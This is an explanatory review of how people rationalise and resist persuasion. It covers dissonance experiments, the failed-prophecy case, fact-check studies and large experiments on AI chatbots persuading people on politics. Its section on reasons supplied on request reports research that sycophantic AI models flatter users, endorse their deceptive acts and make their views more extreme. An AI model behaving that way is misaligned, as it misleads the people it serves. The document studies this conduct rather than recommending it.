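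*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of this prediction. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. The researchers modelled the test on a 1983 experiment that had only ten students in each group and reported an implausibly large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. In nearly all the laboratories, the unwelcome proposal was a rise in tuition fees.

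| What students did | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Favoured the proposal afterwards (1–9) | Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for it after a reminder that they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | 2.61 |
| Argued for it on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other topics after a reminder that they could refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Writing the arguments did affect their attitudes. Students who had argued for the proposal after the reminder were 0.46 points more favourable to it than those who had written about other topics, equivalent to about 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Most remained firmly against it, which fits Kunda's claim that existing beliefs limit how much people can change their views.

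Students who argued against their own view also felt more conflicted and uncomfortable, as Festinger would have expected. But this discomfort did not explain why their opinions changed. Among students who argued for the proposal after the reminder, those who reported the most discomfort liked it least afterwards. This is weaker evidence than the result on choice, because the students rated their discomfort after giving their opinions, and those who had come to support the proposal may have remembered the writing as easier than it was.

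A simpler explanation is that the students persuaded themselves by thinking of reasons. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule this out. If it is correct, a person who starts inventing justifications may come to believe them, whether or not they felt bothered by the conflict.

Critics replied that the students without a reminder had still felt fairly free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, point out that the low-choice groups in nine earlier studies felt even freer, yet researchers took those results as support for the theory. They worry that the theory's defenders can explain any result, because if attitudes don't change, someone can always say that people relieved their dissonance another way, such as by trivialising the matter. Sleegers and colleagues tested only one method, so they do not claim to have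 disproved the theory.

The result also removes one of Kunda's arguments. She had considered whether people in these experiments simply move towards whatever extreme position they have just expressed. She doubted that this was the full explanation, because earlier studies had found no change in people who had little choice. In the larger test, people with little choice changed just as much as the others. Her evidence about memory does not depend on this argument.

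### The flood that never came

The most famous story about dissonance is that of Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago. In 1954 she predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under false pretences, along with several paid observers. When no flood came, Martin said the group had spread so much light that God had called it off. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the three researchers reported that the committed believers kept their faith and began seeking converts, which they had hardly done before.

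*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to dispute this account. The group had been recruiting for months. One of Martin's closest followers, the physician Charles Laughead, had sent an announcement to more than fifty editors and publishers. *When Prophecy Fails* says that none of them printed it, but Kelly found it in a magazine from September 1954. Three days before the predicted flood, Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing".

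The researchers also helped to produce the rationalisation they had come to observe. Martin's followers believed that Riecken had a special spiritual rank. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. When he returned and said his doubts had gone, she brightened and wrote the message about God's mercy.

The group soon broke up. In 1955 a UFO magazine reported that Martin said she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. None of the 24 later volumes of her teachings mentions the prophecy. Kelly adds that researchers who followed other groups after failed prophecies generally found that recruitment fell or did not increase.

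Kelly accepts that the believers held on to the revised message for some days, and that Martin and the Laugheads kept believing in aliens. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objects that their commitment to UFO beliefs deepened, and that flaws in one study do little to weaken the idea of dissonance. Laughead's retreat also looks like a rationalisation, because he would not have needed to reinterpret the prophecy if he had simply accepted that it was false. He suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", which changes what the aliens had promised so that they still told the truth.

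The case therefore no longer supports the claim that failed predictions make believers recruit harder. It is still a fair example of people giving up a specific claim while protecting the larger belief behind it. But it provides little evidence of how common this is, particularly because the researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group.

A commenter on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong discussion of Kelly's article, noted the irony that, if Kelly is right, Festinger's team made a bold prediction, saw it fail, and then campaigned successfully to spread their theory. But Kelly argues that they knew their account was false, which would make this deception rather than rationalisation.

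### When an afterthought is useful

*Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) argues that rationalisation can be useful. People often act from instinct, habit or custom, which can contain good information that they have never put into words. When people ask what beliefs and desires would have made an action sensible, and then adopt them, they make some of that information available for later reasoning.

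A woman might cross the road to avoid a dog before she has had time to think, and afterwards tell herself that it looked aggressive. That thought did not cause her to cross, so it is false as an explanation of her behaviour. But her instinct may have been responding to something real about the dog, and now that she has put it into words, she can warn the person behind her.

*Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020), a reply to Cushman, accepts that rationalisation may reveal hidden intuitions but rejects the claim that rationalisations are right on average, because a habit of mind that helps in some areas of life can mislead in many others. For example, a craving for fat and salt was probably a useful guide when food was scarce, but someone who craves bacon today and concludes "my body must need it" is basing a belief on a guide that is out of date.

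In another reply, *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, Stafford thinks psychologists have overstated the evidence for rationalisation. The small shifts in the tuition-fee experiment fit that view better than the dramatic shifts in older studies do.

Cushman's argument also implies that showing that somebody thought of a reason only afterwards does not prove the reason wrong, so a persuader in a debate still has to answer it.

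### From Anna Freud to a film of an initiation rite

Anna Freud's *The Ego and the Mechanisms of Defence* (1936) lists ten defences, such as repression and projection, against feelings that a person finds hard to bear. She leaves intellectualisation off this list and describes it in a later chapter, about adolescents who debate love, politics and philosophy with impressive insight but don't behave any differently as a result. A boy might speak nobly about what lovers owe each other but treat his girlfriends callously. She thought such talk let adolescents deal with frightening impulses at a safe distance.

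Later writers used the term "intellectualisation" loosely. Kestenbaum reviewed their definitions in *A Study of the Defense Mechanism of Intellectualization* and defined it as increased thinking that itself dampens emotion. By this definition, the person's attention can stay on the disturbing subject, so intellectualisation is not a form of avoidance.

Joseph Speisman, Richard Lazarus, Arnold Mordkoff and Les Davison tested the idea in a 1964 experiment. They showed people a silent film of an Aboriginal Australian initiation rite, in which older men cut the genitals of adolescent boys with a sharp stone. Viewers saw the film in one of four versions:

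- **Trauma.** The commentary stressed the pain, the danger and the cruelty.
- **Denial.** The commentary played down the harm and presented the boys as happy to take part.
- **Intellectualisation.** The commentary described the rite in the detached manner of an anthropologist.
- **Silence.** There was no commentary.

The researchers recorded heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat under stress. Skin conductance was highest with the trauma commentary, lower with silence, and lowest with the denial and intellectual commentaries. The intellectual commentary tended to work better for students, and the denial commentary for a group of airline executives.

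This experiment studied distress rather than resistance to argument. The film didn't argue for anything, and the researchers didn't measure whether viewers changed their minds. They also supplied the detached perspective, which people who intellectualise have to produce themselves.

A link with persuasion is still plausible. *The self control of emotional reactions to stressful film* (1972) notes that most research of this kind had looked at how people reduce painful emotions, although losing an emotion can sometimes harm a person or their society. Fear of cancer is unpleasant, but it may also lead someone to change their breakfast. If thinking about epidemiology removes the fear, the warning may be much less persuasive.

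Nobody seems to have tested this directly, by giving people a strong argument, asking some of them to treat it as an academic exercise, and comparing what they believe and do afterwards. The closest evidence suggests that detachment can also make people more open. Eran Halperin and colleagues (2013), in *Can Emotion Regulation Change Political Attitudes in Intractable Conflicts?*, trained some Israelis to look at upsetting pictures as a scientist would, coldly and analytically. They later supported conciliatory policies towards Palestinians more than untrained participants did. Anger had probably been supporting their existing view, whereas the bacon eater's fear supports the message. If so, whether detachment protects a view may depend on whether the emotion it reduces supports that view or the message.

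### Agreeing and changing nothing

Someone can explain the difference between relative and absolute risk over dinner, agree that processed meat causes cancer, and eat bacon the next morning. They judged the evidence correctly but never asked what they should eat as a result. A good discussion can even feel like dealing with the problem.

Moral philosophers are useful to study here because they discuss moral arguments for a living. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed professors in the United States. Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of professors outside philosophy, and this difference was not statistically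 reliable.

This fits Anna Freud's description, but it doesn't show that the ethicists were defending themselves against anything. Some may have found it hard to stop eating meat, and someone who objects only to eating it regularly can eat it now and then without being inconsistent.

Arguments can also change what people do. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer later assigned students in large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. Receipts from campus restaurants showed that meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent of the meat group's purchases, while the charity group's share did not change.

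Researchers who measure only agreement will count people as persuaded even if they can discuss an argument about what they eat fluently but are unmoved by it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure agreement, so they could miss this kind of resistance.

### Reasons on request

Kunda argues that people can believe what they want only if they can build a case for it, and that their own knowledge and imagination limit the cases they can build. A chatbot loosens that limit by supplying arguments they hadn't thought of. Someone who has run out of excuses for eating bacon every day can ask for ten reasons why it is fine, and in seconds will have points about protein, the weaknesses of dietary studies and the small absolute risk. Many of these points will be true. The list may also feel more objective than the person's own thoughts because it came from elsewhere, even though the person asked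 for only one side.

A chatbot can also make rationalising harder. If the eater brings up smoking, an accurate assistant will say that researchers usually adjust for it. The effect therefore depends largely on whether the assistant corrects its users or agrees with them too readily, which is called sycophancy. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

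*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared how 11 models and human advisers responded to people who described something they had done. The models endorsed the users' actions about 50 per cent more often than the humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating somebody. If humans approved of 40 actions in 100, the models would approve of about 60.

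Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a less agreeable one. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured what people intended to do, and part of the difference may have come from the other chatbot making people more willing to apologise. Similarly, Atamer and colleagues found that an AI's agreement raised people's confidence in their choices.

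*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Steve Rathje and colleagues, 2025) found similar effects on political views in three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. The researchers also tested the effects of the chatbot's facts and its validation of the user separately. One-sided facts made people's views more extreme and certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Kunda's theory would predict this, because people need material to build a case for their views, which praise doesn't provide.

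Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. People may never question a source that gives them excuses, even if they are quick to suspect one that disagrees with them.

Sycophancy can mislead people even when they have no stake in the answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule about numbers with the help of an AI. Some received examples chosen to fit their current guess, and became more confident without getting closer to the rule. People who received examples drawn at random from those that obeyed the rule discovered it about five times as often as people who used an ordinary chatbot. Participants had little reason to prefer one rule to another, so biased examples alone can produce false confidence. Wanting to be right could make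 this worse.

Sycophantic assistants could also make AI persuaders less effective. A voter who cannot rebut a campaign chatbot's argument can paste it into another assistant and ask what is wrong with it. The reply may contain a sound objection the voter would not have found alone, or only a plausible excuse for ignoring a good argument, and the voter may not be able to tell which.

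## How do people accept the facts and deny that they matter?

People can also accept every fact in a message but deny that anything follows from it. A smoker who agrees that cigarettes cause lung cancer can call the risk unimportant ("everyone dies of something"), say that something else outweighs it ("it is the only thing that calms me down"), claim to be an exception ("cancer doesn't run in my family") or treat smoking as a matter of personal choice rather than health ("how I live is up to me"). A persuader who responds with more evidence that cigarettes cause cancer is only supporting a claim the smoker already accepts.

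### Calling the matter unimportant

Trivialisation means easing a conflict between beliefs or actions by deciding that it matters less. Festinger already allowed for this in his theory of dissonance. He thought people could treat the conflicting thoughts as less important instead of changing them or adding others (Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm, 2020, *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction*).

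The textbook ratio, D ÷ (D + C), gives a rough idea of how playing down a fact could reduce dissonance. A smoker whose thought about cancer (D) and reasons for smoking (C) each have an importance of 4 starts at 0.5. If they cut the importance of the thought about cancer to 1, the ratio falls to 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. But if they decide that nothing about smoking matters much and cut both to 1, the ratio is still 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. Festinger believed that conflicts between unimportant thoughts bother people less, and the ratio leaves this out.

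*Trivialization* (Simon, Greenberg and Brehm, 1995) reports four studies of people who had acted against their own attitudes. When the researchers drew people's attention to their existing attitude, people kept it and trivialised the conflict, treating it as unimportant. In another study, people either changed their attitude or trivialised the conflict, depending on which option the researchers offered first. People also trivialised the conflict after the researchers reminded them of a more important issue. Similarly, Festinger had imagined a smoker who learns all about car accidents, so that the risk from cigarettes seems small compared with the risk of driving (recounted in *A Theory of Predictive Dissonance*).

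In *Forced compliance, misattribution and trivialization* (Joule and Martinie, 2008), participants wrote arguments for selective university admission after being told they could refuse. Some could blame any discomfort on supposed ultrasound waves that the researchers had exposed them to. These people trivialised, or played down the importance of the matter, instead of changing their attitudes. This suggests they still had a conflict to resolve, although unchanged attitudes would normally suggest otherwise. Across the experiment, people who trivialised did not change their attitude.

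If people tend to resolve a conflict in only one way at a time, the order of the questions affects what researchers find. People may change their view if researchers first ask how much they agree, but they may not need to if they can first say that the topic hardly matters. Experiments that ask only about agreement give them no chance to say this.

These results call for caution because they come from the same family of experiments as the tuition-fee test in 39 laboratories, where giving students a choice had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Sleegers and colleagues found that studies in this field were often too small to detect the effects being tested. In a larger study of 308 people, Starzyk, Fabrigar and colleagues (2009) found that whether people responded by trivialising or by changing their attitude depended on both how important the attitude was and whether they had just been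 reminded of its importance. In all of these studies, people were also responding to something they had done themselves, and dismissing someone else's message may work differently.

### Letting something else outweigh it

In 1998 supporters of President Bill Clinton learnt that he had lied about an affair with Monica Lewinsky, a White House intern. In a study published in 2000, the marketing researcher Rohini Ahluwalia tracked how people's judgments of him changed. According to Fransen and colleagues, strongly committed supporters came to treat honesty and morality as less important in a politician, and intelligence and strong leadership as more important. They did this most when the information about the affair had become hard to refute. This fits Abelson's guess that people try denial before anything more elaborate.

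Ahluwalia also found that committed people didn't let criticism of one quality affect their opinion of others. When most people learn something bad about a politician or a product, their opinion of the other qualities drops too. A loyal phone owner who hears that the phone gets poor reception will think less of its reception, but not of its design or durability.

A simple model treats an overall opinion as a weighted average:

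opinion = sum of (weight of each quality × rating of that quality).

The invented figures below are for a voter who rates a politician from 0 to 10.

| | Weights (honesty / intelligence / leadership) | Ratings | Overall opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scandal | 40% / 30% / 30% | 8 / 9 / 8 | 8.3 |
| Honesty falls, nothing else changes | 40% / 30% / 30% | 2 / 9 / 8 | 5.9 |
| The damage also spreads to other qualities | 40% / 30% / 30% | 2 / 8 / 6 | 5.0 |
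| Honesty falls and gets less weight | 20% / 40% / 40% | 2 / 9 / 8 | 7.2 |

The voter in the last row fully accepts the news and rates the politician's honesty as low as anyone else does. But their overall opinion falls by only 1.1 points, compared with 3.3 for a voter who also rates the politician lower on other traits.

Voters on the right have done much the same. In 2011 the Public Religion Research Institute asked Americans whether an elected official who behaves immorally in private can still behave ethically in public life. Thirty per cent of white evangelical Protestants said yes. In October 2016, when Donald Trump was the Republican candidate, 72 per cent did. These were separate samples, so they don't show which individuals changed their minds, but it is very unlikely that so many rethought the question for reasons unconnected with the election.

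People can have good reasons to give a quality little weight. Many voters have always cared more about a politician's policies than about the politician's marriage. A fair test of those reasons is whether they give the same quality the same weight when judging an opponent.

### Deciding that the risk is for other people

Optimism bias is the tendency to think that bad things are more likely to happen to others than to oneself. Fransen and colleagues note that people may also exaggerate how much control they have, as when a smoker plans to stop before any harm is done. *Smokers' unrealistic optimism about their risk*, by Neil Weinstein, Stephen Marcus and Richard Moser (2005), reports a telephone survey of 6,369 Americans, 1,245 of them smokers. Smokers underestimated how much higher their risk of lung cancer was than a non-smoker's, and thought their own risk was lower than the average smoker's.

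It is tempting to conclude that most of them must be wrong, but most people in a group can have a below-average risk. Suppose that 10 smokers in every 100 have a 60 per cent risk of some disease and the other 90 have a 10 per cent risk. The average is

(10 × 60% + 90 × 10%) ÷ 100 = 15%,

and 90 of the 100 are right to think they are below it. The trouble is that smokers rarely know which group they are in. A lack of cancer in the family is some evidence of lower risk, but smoking itself causes most lung cancer.

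*How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, by Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Ray Dolan (2011), examined how this optimism persists when people learn the facts. Nineteen people estimated their chance of experiencing each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. They then learnt how common each one was among people like them and estimated again. They adjusted their estimates more when the news was better than they had expected than when it was worse. Punit Shah and colleagues later argued that this method can produce the same pattern in people with no bias, so the experiment is less convincing than it first looked.

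Smokers also combine several kinds of excuse. Oakes, Chapman and colleagues (2004), in *Bulletproof skeptics in life's jungle*, sorted the beliefs of Australian smokers into four types. "Sceptic" beliefs are doubts about the medical evidence, "bulletproof" beliefs are that the smoker is personally immune, "jungle" beliefs are that life is full of risks anyway, and "worth it" beliefs are that the risk is a fair price for smoking. A smoker can hold any of the last three and still accept what scientists have found about smokers in general.

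Unlike a warning on a cigarette packet, an AI system can ask how long someone has smoked, how much, and who in the family has been ill, and then estimate that person's risk instead of the average. Smokers will find a figure based on their own answers harder to dismiss as being about other people, though they can still decide that smoking is worth the risk.

### Saying it was never about facts

*Why People "Fly from Facts"*, a Scientific American article by Troy Campbell and Justin Friesen, opens with a parent who claims that a study linked vaccines to autism. Someone replies that the researcher lost his medical licence and that later research found no link. The parent then says that it is still a parent's right to decide. The parent has moved from a factual claim to one that no study of vaccines could refute.

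Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015) tested this in *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability*. They gave 174 Americans supposed scientific findings that either supported or contradicted their position on same-sex marriage. Findings about how well children do with same-sex parents, for instance, could bear on whether such marriages should be legal. People who read unwelcome findings were more likely than those who read welcome ones to say that the issue was a matter of moral opinion, and less likely to say that their view rested on facts. This was true of both supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage.

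In another experiment, 117 religious people read either an article critical of religion or a neutral one. Among the most religious, those who read the criticism gave more reasons for their faith that nobody could test.

The result on same-sex marriage does not show which group misdescribed its view. The people who retreated to morality may have understated how much the facts mattered to them, or those with the facts on their side may have overstated it. For example, someone who has always supported same-sex marriage as a matter of equal rights might happily mention a favourable study about children, even though an unfavourable one would not have changed their mind.

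Friesen and colleagues also found that people hold beliefs more strongly when they think those beliefs can't be tested. They reminded about half of 179 Americans that much of President Obama's record was open to testing, then asked everyone to rate his performance in five areas, including job creation. The reminder narrowed the gap between his supporters and opponents by about 40 per cent. In a group of 103 believers, some read that science could never test God's existence, and others that it might one day do so. Among the most religious, those who read that it never could expressed stronger faith that God was looking out for them.

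This suggests that a persuader could start by getting people to agree that a question is at least partly factual. An AI can do that as easily as a person can, but the tactic may work less well on someone who has met it before and can see where the conversation is going.

### Corrections that leave support unchanged

During an election campaign, fact-checkers hope that voters who learn of a politician's false statements will think less of the politician. *Processing political misinformation* (Swire, Berinsky and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of this with 1,776 Americans in November 2015. Participants rated their belief in four true and four false statements that Donald Trump had made, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. Only some knew that the statements were his. The researchers then told everyone which statements were true, with a short explanation that cited a non-partisan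 source, and asked for new ratings either immediately or a week later.

Trump's supporters believed statements more when they were attributed to him, while Democrats believed them less. After the false statements were corrected, his supporters believed them less, but their voting preferences stayed the same.

*Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2019), by Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter, Jason Reifler and Thomas Wood, also found that correcting Trump's claims during the 2016 campaign made his supporters' beliefs more accurate but did not lower their opinion of him. The researchers corrected his claim at the Republican convention that violent crime had risen sharply, and later a claim he made in a debate about jobs leaving Ohio and Michigan.

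The result in Swire and colleagues' study may not mean that these voters don't care about the truth. *Does truth matter to voters?* (Aird, Ecker and colleagues, 2018) offers two other explanations. The participants learnt that four of Trump's statements were true and four were false, so the true statements may have offset the false ones. Or they may have thought that eight statements were too few to judge how truthful Trump was in general.

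The second explanation is stronger than it may seem. Suppose a supporter's impression of a politician rests on about 100 past statements, of which they think 60 were true. After four more true statements and four false ones, the share is 64 out of 108, or 59 per cent. If they hear one true and four false instead, it is 61 out of 105, or 58 per cent. In either case, a reasonable person would barely change their opinion. (These figures are invented, and a voter who knew little about the politician would have reason to move further.)

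Aird and colleagues tested how the balance of true and false statements affects people's views of a politician. They showed 370 Australians statements by either Bill Shorten, then the Labor leader, or Malcolm Turnbull, then the Liberal leader. Each participant saw four false statements and either four true ones or one. Support for the politician did not change among people who saw four of each. Those who saw only one true statement liked the politician less, thought him less accurate and were less likely to say they would vote for him. The effects were similar on the left and the right.

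Several of the same researchers repeated the comparison with American politicians. People again felt less favorable toward a politician only when most of the statements were false, and even then the effect was extremely small. Australians may have been more willing to lower their ratings of their leaders because neither Shorten nor Turnbull was popular to begin with.

Aird and colleagues think people resist a correction mainly when accepting it would mean giving up a strong attitude, which could explain why people accept corrections like these so readily. In an earlier experiment by Ecker and others, participants read a report of a shop robbery that police first blamed on Aboriginal Australians, a detail the report later withdrew. Prejudiced participants then reduced their reliance on this detail about as much as other participants did, because they could accept that these robbers were not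 Aboriginal and keep their general prejudice. A Trump supporter can accept a correction about the cost of the Iraq War without giving up anything they value in Trump.

A correction can also change the belief only partly. *Would I lie to you?* notes that people who have seen a false claim and its correction generally still believe the claim more than if they had never seen it. So when attitudes change less than expected after a correction, part of the reason may be that people still partly believe the claim.

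### The same facts and a different culprit

Voters can also agree about what happened but disagree about who caused it. The political scientist Martin Bisgaard studied British voters during the financial crisis that began in 2007, when Labour was in government. In *Bias Will Find a Way* (2015), he reports that Labour supporters came to rate the economy as poorly as other voters did, but became less inclined to hold the government responsible for it.

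A survey over time can't rule out other causes, so Bisgaard followed it with four randomised experiments, which he describes in *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan-Motivated Reasoning* (2019). He gave participants good or bad news about the economy. Supporters of the government and supporters of the opposition both updated their beliefs correctly, but each side then assigned credit and blame to suit its own party.

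Blaming the crisis on foreign banks had some basis, because much of it did start in the American housing market. As with honesty in a politician, the problem is that people apply the reasoning unevenly. A voter who credits the government with growth but blames the world economy for a recession can explain either result, so economic news can no longer count against the government.

This could make reassigning blame an especially easy way to resist an AI that relies on facts. The growth rate is easy to look up, but it is much harder to establish how much of it a government caused, and an honest assistant would have to admit that.

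### When a fact should leave an attitude alone

In the weighted average above, a belief affects an opinion only if it has some weight. Someone who opposes the death penalty because they think the state should never kill a prisoner gives no weight to deterrence. If they learn that executions do deter murder, they should change their belief about deterrence and still oppose the death penalty. The argument didn't address their reason for opposing it, so they aren't avoiding the argument by keeping their opinion.

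Americans tend to overestimate the share of immigrants in the population. In seven survey experiments, Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin told people the true figure (*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, 2019). People's estimates became more accurate, but their attitudes to immigration hardly changed. Perhaps those attitudes did not depend on the number. Someone who worries about wages, language or the rule of law, or who supports immigration out of sympathy for refugees, has little reason to change their mind on learning that there are fewer immigrants than they thought.

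Another reason votes are harder to move than opinions is that a voter can think less of a candidate and still sensibly vote for them. For example, a candidate the voter rates 70 out of 100 might fall to 55 but remain well ahead of an opponent rated 30. Researchers who ask only about voting intentions would miss this drop. Swire and colleagues also asked people how warmly they felt towards Trump, and that did not fall either.

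A view can rest on values without being a mere matter of taste. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, found that people treated ethical statements as almost as objective as scientific facts, and much more objective than social conventions or tastes. Some beliefs that no experiment could test are also worth keeping, such as "genocide is wrong", an example given in The Psychologist's article on research by Friesen and colleagues.

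Two people can hold the same position on an issue while only one of them sees it as a moral matter (Luttrell and Togans, 2021). A persuader therefore can't tell from somebody's position alone whether facts should be able to change it. The simplest way to find out is to ask them, before presenting any evidence, what would change their mind. If somebody says in advance that evidence about deterrence wouldn't, they are not rationalising when they later set it aside.

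Values are open to argument too. In six studies on subjects such as universal healthcare and military spending, Feinberg (2015) found that political arguments were typically more effective when they appealed to their audience's moral values. Human advocates tended to argue from their own values instead. An AI can avoid this habit if its instructions tell it which values to appeal to, so people who shift a disagreement from facts to morality may be less able to resist an AI than they expect.

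### How far the effect of an AI conversation spreads

AI seems to persuade people largely through facts, so we would expect it to change specific beliefs more easily than the attitudes around them. To test this properly, researchers would need to ask people whether a claim is true and, separately, how much it matters to their view. So far, they have mostly measured whether a conversation's effect spreads to other subjects.

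*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment in which people who defended their own side against an AI ended up less polarised than essay writers. In the first session, each participant discussed one of four issues: postal voting, public health policy, trade unions, or oil and gas drilling. Participants also answered questions about the other three. People who defended their own view changed their opinions only on the issue they had discussed.

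That is consistent, because someone who hears good arguments about postal voting learns nothing about oil. But it suggests that the AI changed people's views on one policy and not their political outlook.

The conversations also made people feel warmer towards those who disagreed with them, but this did not last either. The gap between how participants felt about people on each side shrank by about 0.3 standard deviations, but it had widened again by the start of the second session two weeks later. That session dealt with a new issue, so participants were rating different opponents, and some goodwill towards the earlier ones may have lasted. Changes of opinion explained only about 15 per cent of the extra warmth these conversations produced compared with ones in which people had to argue against their own view.

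Conspiracy theories are different. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had an AI argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. The participants came to believe less in that theory and, to a smaller degree, in others that the conversation had not covered. Drilling and postal voting share little except the parties that support them. One plausible reason for the different result is that conspiracy theories rely on a shared idea, that powerful people routinely get away with keeping enormous secrets, and evidence against one theory is some evidence against that idea.

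People may not learn to judge new claims for themselves, even when an AI corrects many of their beliefs in a row. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that could search the web, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

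Talking to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. When their first answer was wrong, they changed it in 81 per cent of conversations. But when they then judged new items without the chatbot, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Their accuracy before each session's conversations also appeared to fall, by 6.8 points from the first session to the last, but this could have been chance.

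The study had no group who judged the same items without ever using a chatbot, so it can't establish that the AI made people worse at detecting fakes. Participants may have been tired or bored by the end of the third session, and Rani and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue could be part of the explanation. The safer conclusion is that four weeks of accurate corrections did not make people noticeably better at detecting fakes on their own.

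Persuasion can change what people intend to do without changing their behaviour as much. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran's *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006) combines 47 experiments, none involving AI, in which researchers had succeeded in changing people's intentions. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour by only 0.36. People forget, run out of time, or find that a good intention is harder to carry out than they had thought.

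Behaviour can also change when opinions don't. A chatbot that tells a candidate's supporters where their polling station is and when it closes may get some of them to vote without changing their opinion of the candidate. Another chatbot might move thousands of people a few points on an opinion scale without getting anyone to act. There is no reason to expect the conversations that change the most opinions to lead to the most action, so researchers who want to know about both have to measure both.

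## How far do people move when an AI argues with them?

In the largest experiments, one conversation with a persuasive AI moved people's political opinions by about 10 percentage points on average. The size of the shift depends on the model, its instructions, the topic and what researchers compare the conversation with. Most of the shift disappears within a year.

Much of this research builds on the conspiracy theory experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. Participants' confidence in the theory they discussed with an AI fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. But the facts supported the AI's position. People disagree about taxes and schools partly because they want different things, so an AI might be less persuasive on ordinary political questions.

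### Nineteen models and 707 issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants talked with one of 19 language models about political statements from a list of 707. The control group had no persuasive conversation. People could collect their fee after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

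In conversation, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 moved them 10.5, and xAI's Grok 3 moved them 9.1. Conversing with GPT-4.5 had a larger effect than reading a 200-word message it wrote, which moved people 6.9 points.

The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to find out what makes an AI more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion |
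|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 pp |
| Training the model with ten times more computing power | 1.6 pp |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 pp |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-source models) | 2.3 pp |
| The same, with commercial models | 0.6 pp |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 pp |

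The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in post-training, the stage in which developers adjust how a model behaves after it has learnt from large amounts of text. This made a bigger difference than the 3.2 points expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Small developers can use such methods too. A small open-source model persuaded people at least as well as the older GPT-4o when a second model chose its replies.

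Tailoring arguments to each person added less than half a point, though many people worry that an AI will find the one argument that works on each of them. Appealing to people's moral values, which helped human advocates in Feinberg's studies, was less effective than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Moving a disagreement from facts to values may therefore protect people better than those studies suggest, unless the models made the appeals badly.

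When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training, they estimated an average shift of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. People who start out disagreeing can rise further, since someone who starts at 90 can rise by only 10.

### Voters in three countries

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than a vote. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots that each argued for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. The chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the shifts in Canada and Poland were larger.

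Participants also said how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows how much more support each candidate had among people who talked to that candidate's chatbot than among those who talked to the rival's.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in support |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 pp |
| | Donald Trump | 2.2 pp |
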